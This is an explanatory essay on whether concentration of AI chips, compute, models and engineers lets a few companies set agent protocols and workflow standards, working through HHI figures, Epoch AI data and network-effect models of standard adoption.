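# Does Concentrated AI Capital Give a Few Companies Power to Set Coordination Standards?

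## What exactly is the claim?

AI capital is the money and assets that companies commit to artificial intelligence, including chips, data centres, cloud capacity, trained models and the engineers who build them. A fairly small group of companies, most of them American, holds a large part of it. Some researchers argue that these holdings also give the companies power over how everyone else coordinates. On this view, the companies with the most computing power and the strongest models may come to set the rules by which software exchanges requests, and the working methods that firms build around that software. Others expect open protocols, rival suppliers, data owners and governments to limit any such power.

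### Agents, protocols and workflow standards

The argument mostly concerns AI agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools, services or other agents. In *Agent Protocols Tech Tree* (2026), the Harvard Library Innovation Lab quotes a shorter definition from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models: "models using tools in a loop". Suppose a user asks an agent for a train ticket. The model reads the request, calls a timetable service, reads the answer, calls a payment service, and continues until it has the ticket. Each call connects software written by different companies, which have to agree beforehand on the call's format.

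That agreement is a protocol, a published set of rules for how software systems exchange requests, data and permissions. *Missing Mechanisms for the Agentic Economy*, an essay in the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, gives the example of HTTP, the protocol used by the World Wide Web. HTTP specifies which data a browser and a web server must exchange, and in what order. A protocol can also affect how one party treats another. An HTTP request includes a line identifying the program that sent it, and a server may answer a command-line program differently from a graphical browser such as Chrome.

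A shared protocol is worth having because it reduces the work of connecting AI applications to tools. If 100 applications each need to work with 1,000 tools, such as calendars, databases and payment services, developers without a common protocol must write a custom link for every pair, or 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 links. With a common protocol, they implement it once for each application and each tool, for a total of 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 implementations. Adding a 101st application would then take one implementation instead of 1,000 new links.

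The saving is this large only if every application needs every tool. If each application used just eleven, developers would write 1,100 custom links and the protocol would save them nothing. Two rival protocols that everybody supported would take 2,200 implementations, still a small fraction of 100,000. Developers are under strong pressure to converge on a few shared protocols, and each new user makes a protocol more useful to the others, which economists call a network effect. But the saving doesn't depend on who writes a protocol's rules or on a rich company owning it.

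Two protocols come up often in this debate. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI applications to tools and data, and Google started Agent2Agent (A2A) for communication between agents from different suppliers. Both had few users at first, and companies were writing rules for agents before most of the eventual users had tried one. In a 2025 survey of organisations by the consultancy McKinsey, most respondents reported no use of agents in most business functions, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

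A workflow standard is a shared format or method that fixes how people and software inside an organisation describe, divide, approve and check a task. For example, an insurer that lets an AI agent process claims must decide which fields a claim must contain, which claims a person must approve, and what record proves that the person reviewed them. If most insurers copied one supplier's choices, those choices would become a de facto standard, meaning a rule or format that most of a market uses although no official body required it. This could happen even if the insurers used entirely different protocols to connect their software.

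### The argument and its hedges

Davit Gondauri and Mikheil Batiashvili, of Business and Technology University in Tbilisi, set out the argument in *The Agentic Economy* (May 2026), starting from the economics of platforms. A platform such as an online marketplace may rank sellers, match them with buyers, set prices and monitor behaviour. They argue that a protocol may go further because it can fix in advance who gets access, what counts as compliance, how payments settle, how parties prove their identity and what an auditor can later see. Markets then become "rule-execution environments". A trader can complain about a marketplace's decision, but a request that breaks a protocol's rules fails.

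Gondauri and Batiashvili write that investment in AI buys compute (the processing capacity used to train and run models), data pipelines, model capability, engineering talent, cloud infrastructure and "the capacity to set workflow ...". They say concentrated investment "can become protocol-setting power" where model access, compute, cloud ecosystems and deployment standards are also concentrated. The actors who hold these "may be better positioned to influence the rules" by which firms, markets and public systems coordinate in future.

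The two authors hedge their claim with "can" and "may", attach a condition to it, and call concentrated investment a possible sign of unequal power over coordination. They also expect the outcome to depend on institutions, so the same technology could spread its benefits widely in one setting and produce "concentrated protocol rent" in another. Rent, in economics, is income above what it takes to keep a resource in use. Protocol rent is then the extra income a party collects because others have to work through rules it controls. For example, a company might run a registry that every tool must join before agents will call it. If running the registry costs a tenth of a cent per call and the company can charge two cents because nobody has another way in, most of the fee is protocol rent. If other registries are open to all and the company charges two cents for a better service, it is earning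 an ordinary profit.

Gondauri and Batiashvili conclude from this that smaller economies that only import AI tools may become dependent users with no part in setting the rules. They also conclude that competition authorities should look at control over models, cloud infrastructure and protocol standards as well as prices and market shares.

Their argument is partly circular. They list "deployment standards" among the things that must already be concentrated before capital turns into power over standards, and "the capacity to set workflow standards" among the things that capital buys. Read strictly, both phrases assume part of what the argument has to show. Gondauri and Batiashvili's *Agentic Capital as a Productive Asset in the Agentic Economy* has the same problem. It counts "protocol capital" as one of six kinds of productive asset, alongside model capital and compute capital. If owning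 a protocol counts as owning capital, then holders of capital control protocols by definition. The claim has empirical content only if AI capital means chips, data centres, models, engineers and money, and excludes standards and protocols.

### The evidence from investment figures

*The Agentic Economy* takes its evidence for concentration from Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025), which put private AI investment in 2024 at $109.1 billion in the United States, $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. Gondauri and Batiashvili calculate that the American share of the three-country total is 88.77% and that the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is 0.7951.

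The HHI, a standard measure of how far a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. Squaring gives large firms extra weight. In the example on the U.S. Department of Justice's page *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, four firms hold 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent of a market, so the index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The index approaches zero when many small firms of similar size share a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has all of it. Gondauri and Batiashvili write shares as decimals, so their scale runs from near 0 to 1, and the department's example comes out at 0.26. American competition agencies generally treat a market above 1,800, or 0.18, as highly concentrated.

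For the three countries the sum is 0.8877² + 0.0757² + 0.0366² = 0.7951, more than four times that threshold. But under *Guideline 1* of the U.S. Department of Justice's merger guidelines, officials calculate the index from competing firms' shares of a relevant market, and these figures are countries' shares of investment. The same national totals are compatible with very different levels of concentration among firms. If ten firms had split the American investment equally, and China and Britain each counted as one firm, each American firm would hold 8.88% of the total and the index would be 10 × 0.0888² + 0.0757² + 0.0366², or about 0.086. That is below 0.10, where the agencies begin to call a market moderately concentrated. If one firm had instead received all the American investment, the index would be 0.7951.

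Leaving out every other country also raises the result. Stanford HAI's later report gives a world total of $151.48 billion for 2024, which lowers the American share to about 72% and the index for countries to between 0.52 and 0.53. Gondauri and Batiashvili acknowledge that their figure is not a global index.

Newer data make the mismatch between countries and firms easier to see. Stanford HAI reports that private AI investment in 2025 reached $285.88 billion in the United States, $12.41 billion in China and $5.90 billion in Britain. The same calculation gives an index of about 0.885, so the American lead grew. Investors also funded 1,953 new American AI companies that year, 77.8% more than in 2024. Worldwide, however, the number of funding rounds above $1 billion rose from 15 to 28 and the average round grew by 46%, so the increase in new companies doesn't mean that capital spread out among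 firms. An index of countries captures neither change, and measuring how much of the capital particular firms hold requires separate data.

The measure also misses much of the capital that the argument is about. "Private investment" here means financing, such as venture capital or private equity, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. It excludes what cloud companies spend on their own data centres, such as the $40 billion Google plans to put into data centres and AI infrastructure in Texas. It also excludes state money, such as the estimated $184 billion that Chinese government guidance funds, which invest for both profit and policy, put into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Private investment in China was $131.8 billion between 2013 and 2025. The broader corporate total that Gondauri and Batiashvili also use, $252.3 billion for 2024 from Stanford HAI's *Artificial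 Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), adds mergers, minority stakes and public offerings. This makes it a better measure of the size of the boom, but it still doesn't show who can set a standard.

There is a more basic gap on the side of the rules. Gondauri and Batiashvili describe an economy's "action capacity", its ability to select, execute, verify, correct and govern economic action, as a function of nine variables:

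AC = F(H, K, M, R, P, C, En, T, Ω)

M stands for the capacity of models and software agents, C for compute and P for the quality of protocols. The other terms are human judgement, conventional capital, robots, energy, auditable trust, and uncertainty together with institutional constraints. The authors present the function as a way of organising evidence and do not estimate it. They say they did not measure P because that would require records from particular industries, such as failure rates of software interfaces and logs of automated payments. They also outline an index of coordination friction but leave its calculation to later work. Even a good measure of P would not answer the main question, because it would describe how well protocols work, not who controls them. The claim also needs a link from M and C to control over the rules, and the function does not contain one.

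Their four formal hypotheses concern firms' adoption of AI, electricity demand, industrial robots and jobs, not power over protocols. They present the idea that capital could bring such power as an interpretation of the investment figures, which seems fair. It is a plausible conjecture about the effects capital might have, but the figures don't measure those effects.

### Four conditions

To test the conjecture one has to break it into parts that could turn out false. Protocol-setting power is the ability to get others to adopt one's own rules, and to keep changing or enforcing them to one's advantage. For concentrated AI capital to produce it, four things have to hold:

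1. A few firms hold most of the inputs, meaning chips, cloud capacity, models and engineers.
2. Other organisations adopt those firms' rules because of that capital.
3. Adoption gives the firms continuing control over the rules.
4. Leaving is costly for the organisations that adopted them.

If AI inputs are concentrated but the rest of the claim is false, the result is ordinary market power, where a few suppliers can charge a lot for compute but their customers coordinate however they like. The hardest part to establish is probably that a company's standards spread because of its capital. A rich company's protocol may spread because it came early, works well or is free, and the test is whether it would have spread just as far if a small company had published it. Control is a separate question, because a company can publish a protocol that everyone uses and then hand over the right to change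 it.

The cost of leaving a protocol, or switching cost, depends on what everyone else does. Suppose there are 100 applications and 1,000 tools. Moving one application to a new protocol takes a single implementation, but if it moves alone, it loses access to every tool that uses only the old one. The move may therefore be ruinous even if it takes little programming, at least until the tools support both protocols.

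The opposing view disputes several of these conditions. The Harvard Library Innovation Lab argues that in many ways no company or government is in charge of agents, because they are made from a language model, a small control loop and a set of tools, none of which is complex or tightly controlled. It points out that there are many language models, including powerful open ones that run on a local machine. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can stop others from building agents, but a weaker reason to think that nobody can set the terms on which those agents reach customers, data and payments. *Agentic Economy* (2026), a different article in *Communications of the ACM* despite the similar title, leaves open who will control the way agents interact, and points to the market power of existing intermediaries such as Amazon, Expedia and OpenTable. Expedia and OpenTable owe their position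 to the customers and businesses they bring together, so some of the companies that end up setting the rules may hold relatively little AI capital.

Writing a rule, profiting from it and enforcing it are also distinct roles, which different organizations can hold. Asimov's Addendum compares protocols to accounting rules, where the roles are divided this way. In the United States, a private board writes the accounting standards, the Securities and Exchange Commission enforces them on listed companies, and accounting firms earn fees from the work the standards create. The roles can be divided similarly for AI agents. Anthropic wrote MCP, but a cloud company that had no part in writing it can make money by hosting the tools that use it. Enforcement might fall to whoever runs the orchestrator, the software that receives a user's request and decides which tools or agents will handle it. That company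 can refuse to call any tool that lacks a particular security certificate, even if another company wrote the protocol. A company could therefore write the industry's most widely used protocol, earn very little from it, and be unable to stop a rival from ignoring many of its rules.

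## How concentrated are chips, cloud capacity, models and engineers?

Some inputs to AI are more concentrated than others. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced AI chips, and one American company designs most of them. Data centre ownership is less concentrated, though five American firms account for most of it. The leading models come from a handful of labs that keep overtaking each other. The published figures on engineers are old and limited.

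Most of the usable numbers come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how many AI chips exist and who has them. Its open database, *AI Chip Sales*, draws on company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It measures capacity in equivalents of the H100, a chip that Nvidia released in 2022. For example, Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' stated specifications, and real performance can differ.

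### Chips

By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and over 66% of the computing capacity. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives a breakdown for the last quarter of 2025, in H100-equivalents: 2.96 million for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. The HHI for these five is

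0.656² + 0.216² + 0.050² + 0.049² + 0.029² ≈ 0.48

The index is more than two and a half times the American threshold for high concentration. This result is fairly robust to errors in the data, which can be large. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the group raised its estimate of TPU capacity by 36% in January 2026 and cut its count of one Amazon chip from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million in March. If the Google figure above were too low by another 36%, the index would still be 0.45.

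Press reports give very different shares for Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts it at about three-fifths of AI computing power, and Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) at approximately 70% of the chip market. Koh (2026), in *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill*, cites industry estimates of around 80% for high-end data-centre chips. *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives about 90% for AI accelerators. The shares probably differ partly because of Google and Amazon, which have designed chips mainly for their own data centres. With those two included, Nvidia supplies 66% of the quarter's worldwide capacity and the HHI is 0.48. Excluding them raises Nvidia's share to 89% and the HHI to 0.80, which describes the choice facing a company that wants to buy chips outright.

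That boundary is starting to move. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology companies, noted from Google's results that in the second quarter of 2026 it recorded its first revenue from TPU systems delivered to customers' own data centres. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, shipped two million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter, double the quarter before. But the total capacity sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. If the market kept to that pace, two million would be 22 to 26% of it, depending on how Broadcom's financial quarters line up with the calendar. Google had 21.6% at the end of 2025, so its share grew modestly at most.

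Other evidence on the trend is mixed. Tom's Hardware cites a projection that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, the highest share since 2023. The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers* describes Nvidia's smaller rivals winning customers by November 2026. But Chen (2026) reported in June, in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, that Nvidia's dominance was spreading from training models to running them (inference), where challengers had seen their best opportunity.

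Chip manufacturing is much more concentrated than chip design. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Huawei, which had roughly 6% of chips in 2025, uses a separate supply chain because American export controls restricted its access to TSMC. If TSMC made all the other chips, the HHI for manufacturing would be about 0.9. Three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory that goes into the chips, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits on silicon. None of these suppliers has a leading AI model, and a definition of AI capital limited to American technology companies would exclude all of them except Micron, one of the three memory makers.

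### Data centres and cloud capacity

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) traced AI chips to their owners using company filings, capital spending and its own study of large data centres. It found that Google held the equivalent of about five million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta about 2.25 million and Oracle just over one million. Epoch AI calculates that the five together own 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024.

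The five firms have a combined share of 71%, but the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is moderate because no single owner is much larger than the rest. On a world total of 20 million, the five firms contribute about 0.124 to the index. Epoch AI cannot identify a significant minority of the remaining owners. If none of the remaining owners is bigger than Oracle, they add at most about 0.015, which puts the index between 0.12 and 0.14. American agencies would call that moderately concentrated.

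*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by researchers at Georgetown University, Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose rapidly while the share held by governments and universities fell. Chinese firms together owned just over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025, less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta alone. That figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

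Not every large owner of compute rents it out. Meta uses its chips itself, for instance to rank posts and advertisements, while the other four are major cloud suppliers. Their rental business can change quickly. By Tunguz's figures, cloud revenue grew 82% at Google, 40% at Microsoft's Azure and 28% at Amazon in the second quarter of 2026. These growth rates cover ordinary computing as well as AI, and they don't show each supplier's share of the market for rented AI chips. Calculating an HHI for that market would require each supplier's AI revenue.

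### Models and the businesses that use them

Model developers compete for compute before they compete for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives reasonable estimates of how much compute each developer uses. Its medians for December 2025 are below, with ranges that should contain the true figure 90% of the time.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
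|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Among the five labs, the HHI is 0.22. Five equal firms would score 0.20, so the figure mostly reflects the decision to count only five. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that these labs used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest probably goes to smaller developers, openly available models, recommendation systems and AI for fields such as biology and robotics.

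The top two labs' best models are nearly equal in quality. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score per model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* names Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models in November 2026. Globaia, an organisation that charts these scores, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one lab to another, or about once every four months. An HHI doesn't measure this kind of rivalry, because two firms that swap places every quarter can have the same HHI as two firms whose ranking never changes.

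Figures on what businesses use are much weaker. In early 2026 Epoch AI found that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year since passing $1 billion annualised, compared with 3.4-fold for OpenAI since it passed the same mark. Epoch thought Anthropic might overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year. By April more than 1,000 businesses were each paying Anthropic over $1 million a year, twice as many as two months earlier, according to City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal*. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) put the company's third-quarter revenue at $17 billion.

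These sales figures include everyone from consumers to large firms, so they don't measure shares of business use. Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to the labs' models through their own clouds, which makes it harder to tell whose customer a business is. A company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own machines may pay no developer, so any HHI based on revenue would overstate how concentrated model use is.

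### Engineers

Rich companies have also spent heavily to recruit AI researchers. Epoch AI recounts that in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers enormous pay packages to join Meta and hand-delivered soup to some of them. Such bidding is evidence that these researchers are scarce, but it also shows that they can leave, so no company can control its engineers the way Google controls a data centre.

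*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) cites the think tank MacroPolo's count of 2019 papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Google had the most, with Stanford University a distant second. The count is seven years old and measures published research at a time when companies published more freely. It reveals little about who employs the engineers that build large training systems or connect models to business software. Spending accounts add little, since Epoch AI could separate staff costs for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai but not for Anthropic. Calculating a current HHI would require each employer's headcount by skill, because a plain headcount would treat a junior programmer and the designer of a new model as equal.

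### Why these layers concentrate

Vipra and Korinek made an early case that the market for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses, would have room for very few firms at the top. Their starting point is the cost of training. If a model costs F to train and c for each query it answers, a developer serving q queries has an average cost of

F/q + c

Suppose training costs $1 billion and each query costs one cent. A developer with 100 billion queries has an average cost of two cents per query, while a rival with 10 billion has an average cost of eleven. The rival must charge more or lose money. Economists call this an economy of scale. Vipra and Korinek also describe an economy of scope. The same model can plan holidays and check computer code, so one developer can serve both markets more cheaply than two specialists.

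The other causes they give concern supply. Training needs scarce data, compute and skilled people, and whoever secures them first makes it harder for latecomers. This gives model developers a reason to integrate vertically by joining up with the large technology companies that control these inputs. It may also tempt them to extend their power into the applications built on their models. They thought network effects were still fairly minor. Overall, they expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve a market most cheaply, with intense competition among less capable ones.

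Three years later, the second half of that forecast looks right, but the first half looks only partly right. The leading group is small, and its costs are far higher than in 2023, when Vipra and Korinek cited an estimate of over $100 million to train GPT-4. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. That figure isn't strictly comparable because it covers a year of research and serving customers as well as training, but no small company could match it. However, OpenAI, which they called the clear market leader, now shares the top with Anthropic. xAI, now part of SpaceX, was not on their list of principal players but ranked fifth in compute by the end of 2025.

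One reason may be that c, the cost of answering each additional query, turned out not to be negligible. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and about half for answering users. A larger customer base spreads the cost of research and training over more queries, but each additional query still adds to the cost of answering users. In the example above, once the larger developer reaches a trillion queries and the smaller one 100 billion, their average costs per query are 1.1 cents and 2 cents. The smaller developer is still at a disadvantage, but it might overcome this with a better product.

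Scale matters more directly for data centre owners, who need the money to build. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) forecast that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion during the year and still fall short of demand. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Few other companies could spend this much, and the trend suggests that these five can't keep increasing their spending at this rate for long without outside finance.

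Vertical integration has so far mostly taken the form of investments and long contracts. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, nonetheless expected the AI industry to become less competitive. He argued that established companies can hold others back at four points: computing resources, data, access to models and product distribution. The rise in the cloud companies' share of compute from 63% to 71% fits his forecast, but the repeated changes in which model leads fit it less well.

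### Evidence against lasting concentration

A lead in AI loses value quickly because the cost of matching it falls fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some declines are much faster than that average. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. An earlier Epoch AI summary found that costs fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

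The company with the best model keeps an advantage when older capability gets cheaper, as long as customers will pay for the best. Many evidently did in 2026. Demand for leading models grew so fast that the hourly price of renting a chip rose by around 30% in the first months of the year, even as the price of a fixed level of capability fell. Falling prices are therefore stronger evidence that other companies can reach the leaders' past capability than that they can match the leaders' current models.

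Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, do seem to catch up with closed models in months. In one comparison of computer security skill in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The developer of an open-weight model can't raise the price of a copy already on a customer's machine.

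Large American companies have taken up that option. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) covers a report in which the Republican heads of two congressional committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the adopters. Low prices, easy customisation and good performance attracted them. The chairmen also warned that removing the models later would take years. If that is true, even a free model can be hard to leave. The report gives examples but no market share, though it does show that companies able to pay American developers have found substitutes good enough for at least some of their work.

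Open weights weaken the model companies more than they weaken the owners of compute. A business that replaces a paid model with a downloaded one still needs chips to run it, and will often rent them from the same clouds. The switch could therefore reduce OpenAI's revenue without reducing Amazon's.

Compute could become much more concentrated among model developers without any merger. OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers with 20% between them quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI does not present this as a forecast, and the growth rates come from a short and unusual period.

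### Rivals that supply each other

Companies that own different layers depend on one another, often while competing. Google comes closer than any other company to holding AI capital in every layer. It designs chips, owns a quarter of all AI compute, runs a large cloud and develops leading models, but TSMC makes its chips and it still buys from Nvidia. Nvidia in turn depends on customers like Google. Its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026).

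OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. In 2026 Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from its competitor xAI. It may pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for this and part of a second site.

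Some of these companies invest in, supply or buy from one another. By 2023 Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and Alphabet in Anthropic. *Google's TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic* (Parekh, October 2026) reported that OpenAI planned to buy Google's chips and that Oracle would rent Google's chips to its cloud customers. OpenAI is also developing its own chip with Broadcom. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* describes a plan by Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing infrastructure for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first portion, $35 billion, was for Anthropic.

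These ties can limit a company's power or add to it. A cloud provider that refused to serve a rival's model would lose a very large customer to another provider, which limits its power over that rival. But a supplier that is also an investor and a competitor can learn a lot about its customer's plans, and it gains from the customer's success whether or not its own model succeeds.

### Does Anthropic hold compute power?

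Anthropic is the best case for testing what a model company controls, because its plan to sell shares to the public forced it to disclose its obligations. Fortune reported in November that the company had committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Parekh puts the part tied to Google's TPUs at roughly $400 billion, or about 45% of the total. The full amount equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's annual rate of $68 billion, or a little over three years if revenue grew fourfold.

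A commitment on this scale is partly an asset during a shortage. Rivals can't rent the capacity Anthropic has reserved, and a customer this large can ask suppliers to design around its needs. Anthropic can also shift new orders between Google, Amazon and Nvidia, because it runs its models on chips from all three. Losing $400 billion in expected business would hurt Google too.

Anthropic's recent results suggest a weaker position. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that OpenAI presented its larger supply of compute as an advantage over Anthropic, whose chief executive had criticised others for taking excessive risks in spending. Anthropic has to rent a competitor's data centre to serve its customers, so it is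 short of compute now, despite its orders for later years.

Anthropic's exposure also depends on when its payments fall due and which contracts it can cancel, and a headline total doesn't show either. On the available evidence, it has bargaining power over future orders but little control over the capacity it uses today. Any power it has to set standards probably comes more from its models, customers or early start than from owning compute. Google, by contrast, could in principle use its chips and cloud to support its own rules.

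The table compares the layers.

| Layer | Concentration | Direction | Quality of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Very high: HHI 0.48, or 0.80 without Google's and Amazon's own chips | Unclear; rivals are growing fast, but so is the market | Fair; estimates with occasional large revisions |
| Chip manufacturing | Extreme: HHI about 0.9 | Little change outside China | Good on who makes the chips; the index is rough |
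| Ownership of AI compute | Moderate: HHI 0.12–0.14; five firms own 71% | Rising since early 2024 | Fair; many smaller owners unidentified |
| Compute used by leading labs | HHI 0.22 among five labs, which use under half the world total | OpenAI's and Anthropic's share rising | Rough; wide ranges, especially for Google and Meta |
| Frontier models | Two nearly level leaders; no market shares | Frequent changes of leader; open-weight models months behind | Good for test scores, poor for use |
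| Business use of models | Not measurable from the available figures | Anthropic grew faster than OpenAI into 2026; some large firms use Chinese open-weight models | Poor; revenue misses free models |
| Engineers | Unknown | Unknown | Very poor; the count of conference papers dates from 2019 |

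## How could capital turn into the power to set standards?

Owning chips, data centres and models doesn't by itself make anyone adopt the owner's rules. Economists in the 1980s worked out one way money could help: a company can pay the first users to adopt its technology, then charge later users who join because the first ones are already there. Their papers were about products such as telephones, video recorders and personal computers, but the reasoning applies to anything with network effects, including protocols.

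### Expectations and compatibility

Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, modelled firms that sell otherwise identical products to buyers who care how many other people will use the same one. Buyers must choose before they know the answer, so they rely on expectations. The price that firm i can charge is

pᵢ = R + v(yᵢ) − z

Here R is the most anyone would pay if the product had no other users, yᵢ is the number of users buyers expect on the firm's network, v(yᵢ) is the value of a network of that size to each buyer, and z is the total sales of all firms.

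Suppose R is 95, and buyers expect one firm to have 80 users and the other 20. They value those networks at 85 and 25. The first firm can then charge 95 + 85 − 100 = 80, and the second only 95 + 25 − 100 = 20. In this model production is free and each firm's most profitable sales volume equals its price, so the firms sell 80 and 20 units, as buyers expected. A firm can therefore dominate simply because buyers expect it to, though if they had expected the two firms to be equal, that could have come true as well.

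The gap disappears if the two products work together, because every buyer then benefits from both firms' users. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations therefore tend to oppose compatibility, even when society as a whole would gain from it. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth. A joint standard needs every firm's agreement, so the large firm can block it. But a small firm can build an adapter alone, as Honeywell did in the 1960s when it wrote a program that let its mainframes run software made for IBM's.

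Capital may help a company set a standard directly, by making buyers expect it to win. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a long survey of this research, lists deep pockets among the things that might create this expectation, even after a company has lost a round or two. The other factors it lists include reputation, control of a key complement and control of a formal standards effort. A company that buyers expect to win may not have to spend much, because users know it could improve its product if it had to. Its rivals then gain little from ordinary improvements and need a dramatically better product. The survey presents this as a theoretical possibility and doesn't measure how often it happens.

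### Paying the first users

*Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) added sponsors to the theory. A sponsor owns the rights to a technology, so it can afford to promote the technology at a loss and hope to profit once the technology wins. If a technology has no sponsor, any firm can supply it and competition keeps the price at cost, so no firm will spend much on promotion because it couldn't recover the money.

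A small example shows how much difference this makes. Ten early users choose as a group between technologies A and B, and then twenty late users choose as a group. Every user gains 1 for each user of the same technology, counting themselves. Technology A is worth 5 on its own and has an owner. B is worth 10 on its own, has no owner and sells at cost. For simplicity, both cost nothing to produce.

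Each user gets 10 + 30 = 40 if all thirty adopt B, and 5 + 30 = 35 if they all adopt A, so without a sponsor on either side everyone would choose B.

But suppose the early users have already adopted A. The late users get 35 each if they also adopt A and 10 + 20 = 30 each if only they adopt B, so A's owner can charge each of them up to 5. The early users can work out that the late users will follow them, so they compare 35 from A with 40 from B and want 5 each to accept A. The owner pays them 50 in total and later collects 20 × 5 = 100 from the late users. Everyone adopts A even though B is better, and A's owner makes a profit of 50.

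The early users lose nothing, since they get 35 plus the payment of 5. The late users bear the whole loss of 200, because each ends up with 35 − 5 = 30 instead of 40. Of that 200, 50 goes to the owner as profit. The other 150 goes to no one, because thirty people are using a technology that is worth 5 less to each of them.

The owner needs 50 before it earns anything. If it had only 40, it could offer each early user 4. Each would then get 39 from choosing the owner's standard and 40 from choosing B, so B would win. In principle a lender could supply the missing 10, since the plan is profitable. Capital therefore matters here mostly when lenders won't finance such a plan, perhaps because they can't be sure the late users will arrive.

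### If B also has a sponsor

Now suppose B has an equally rich owner. If the early users adopt B, the late users get 40 by following them and only 5 + 20 = 25 by adopting A alone. B's owner can therefore charge each late user 15 and collect 300, whereas A's owner could never collect more than 100. That limits A's owner to offering the early users 10 each, which would bring them to 45. B's owner can match that by offering them 5 each, spending 50 to earn 300, so the better technology wins.

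The late users, however, get 40 − 15 = 25, down from 30 when the worse technology won. Competition between two rich sponsors has led to the better technology being adopted and given the early users a bonus, but it has also left the late users with an owner who can charge them more.

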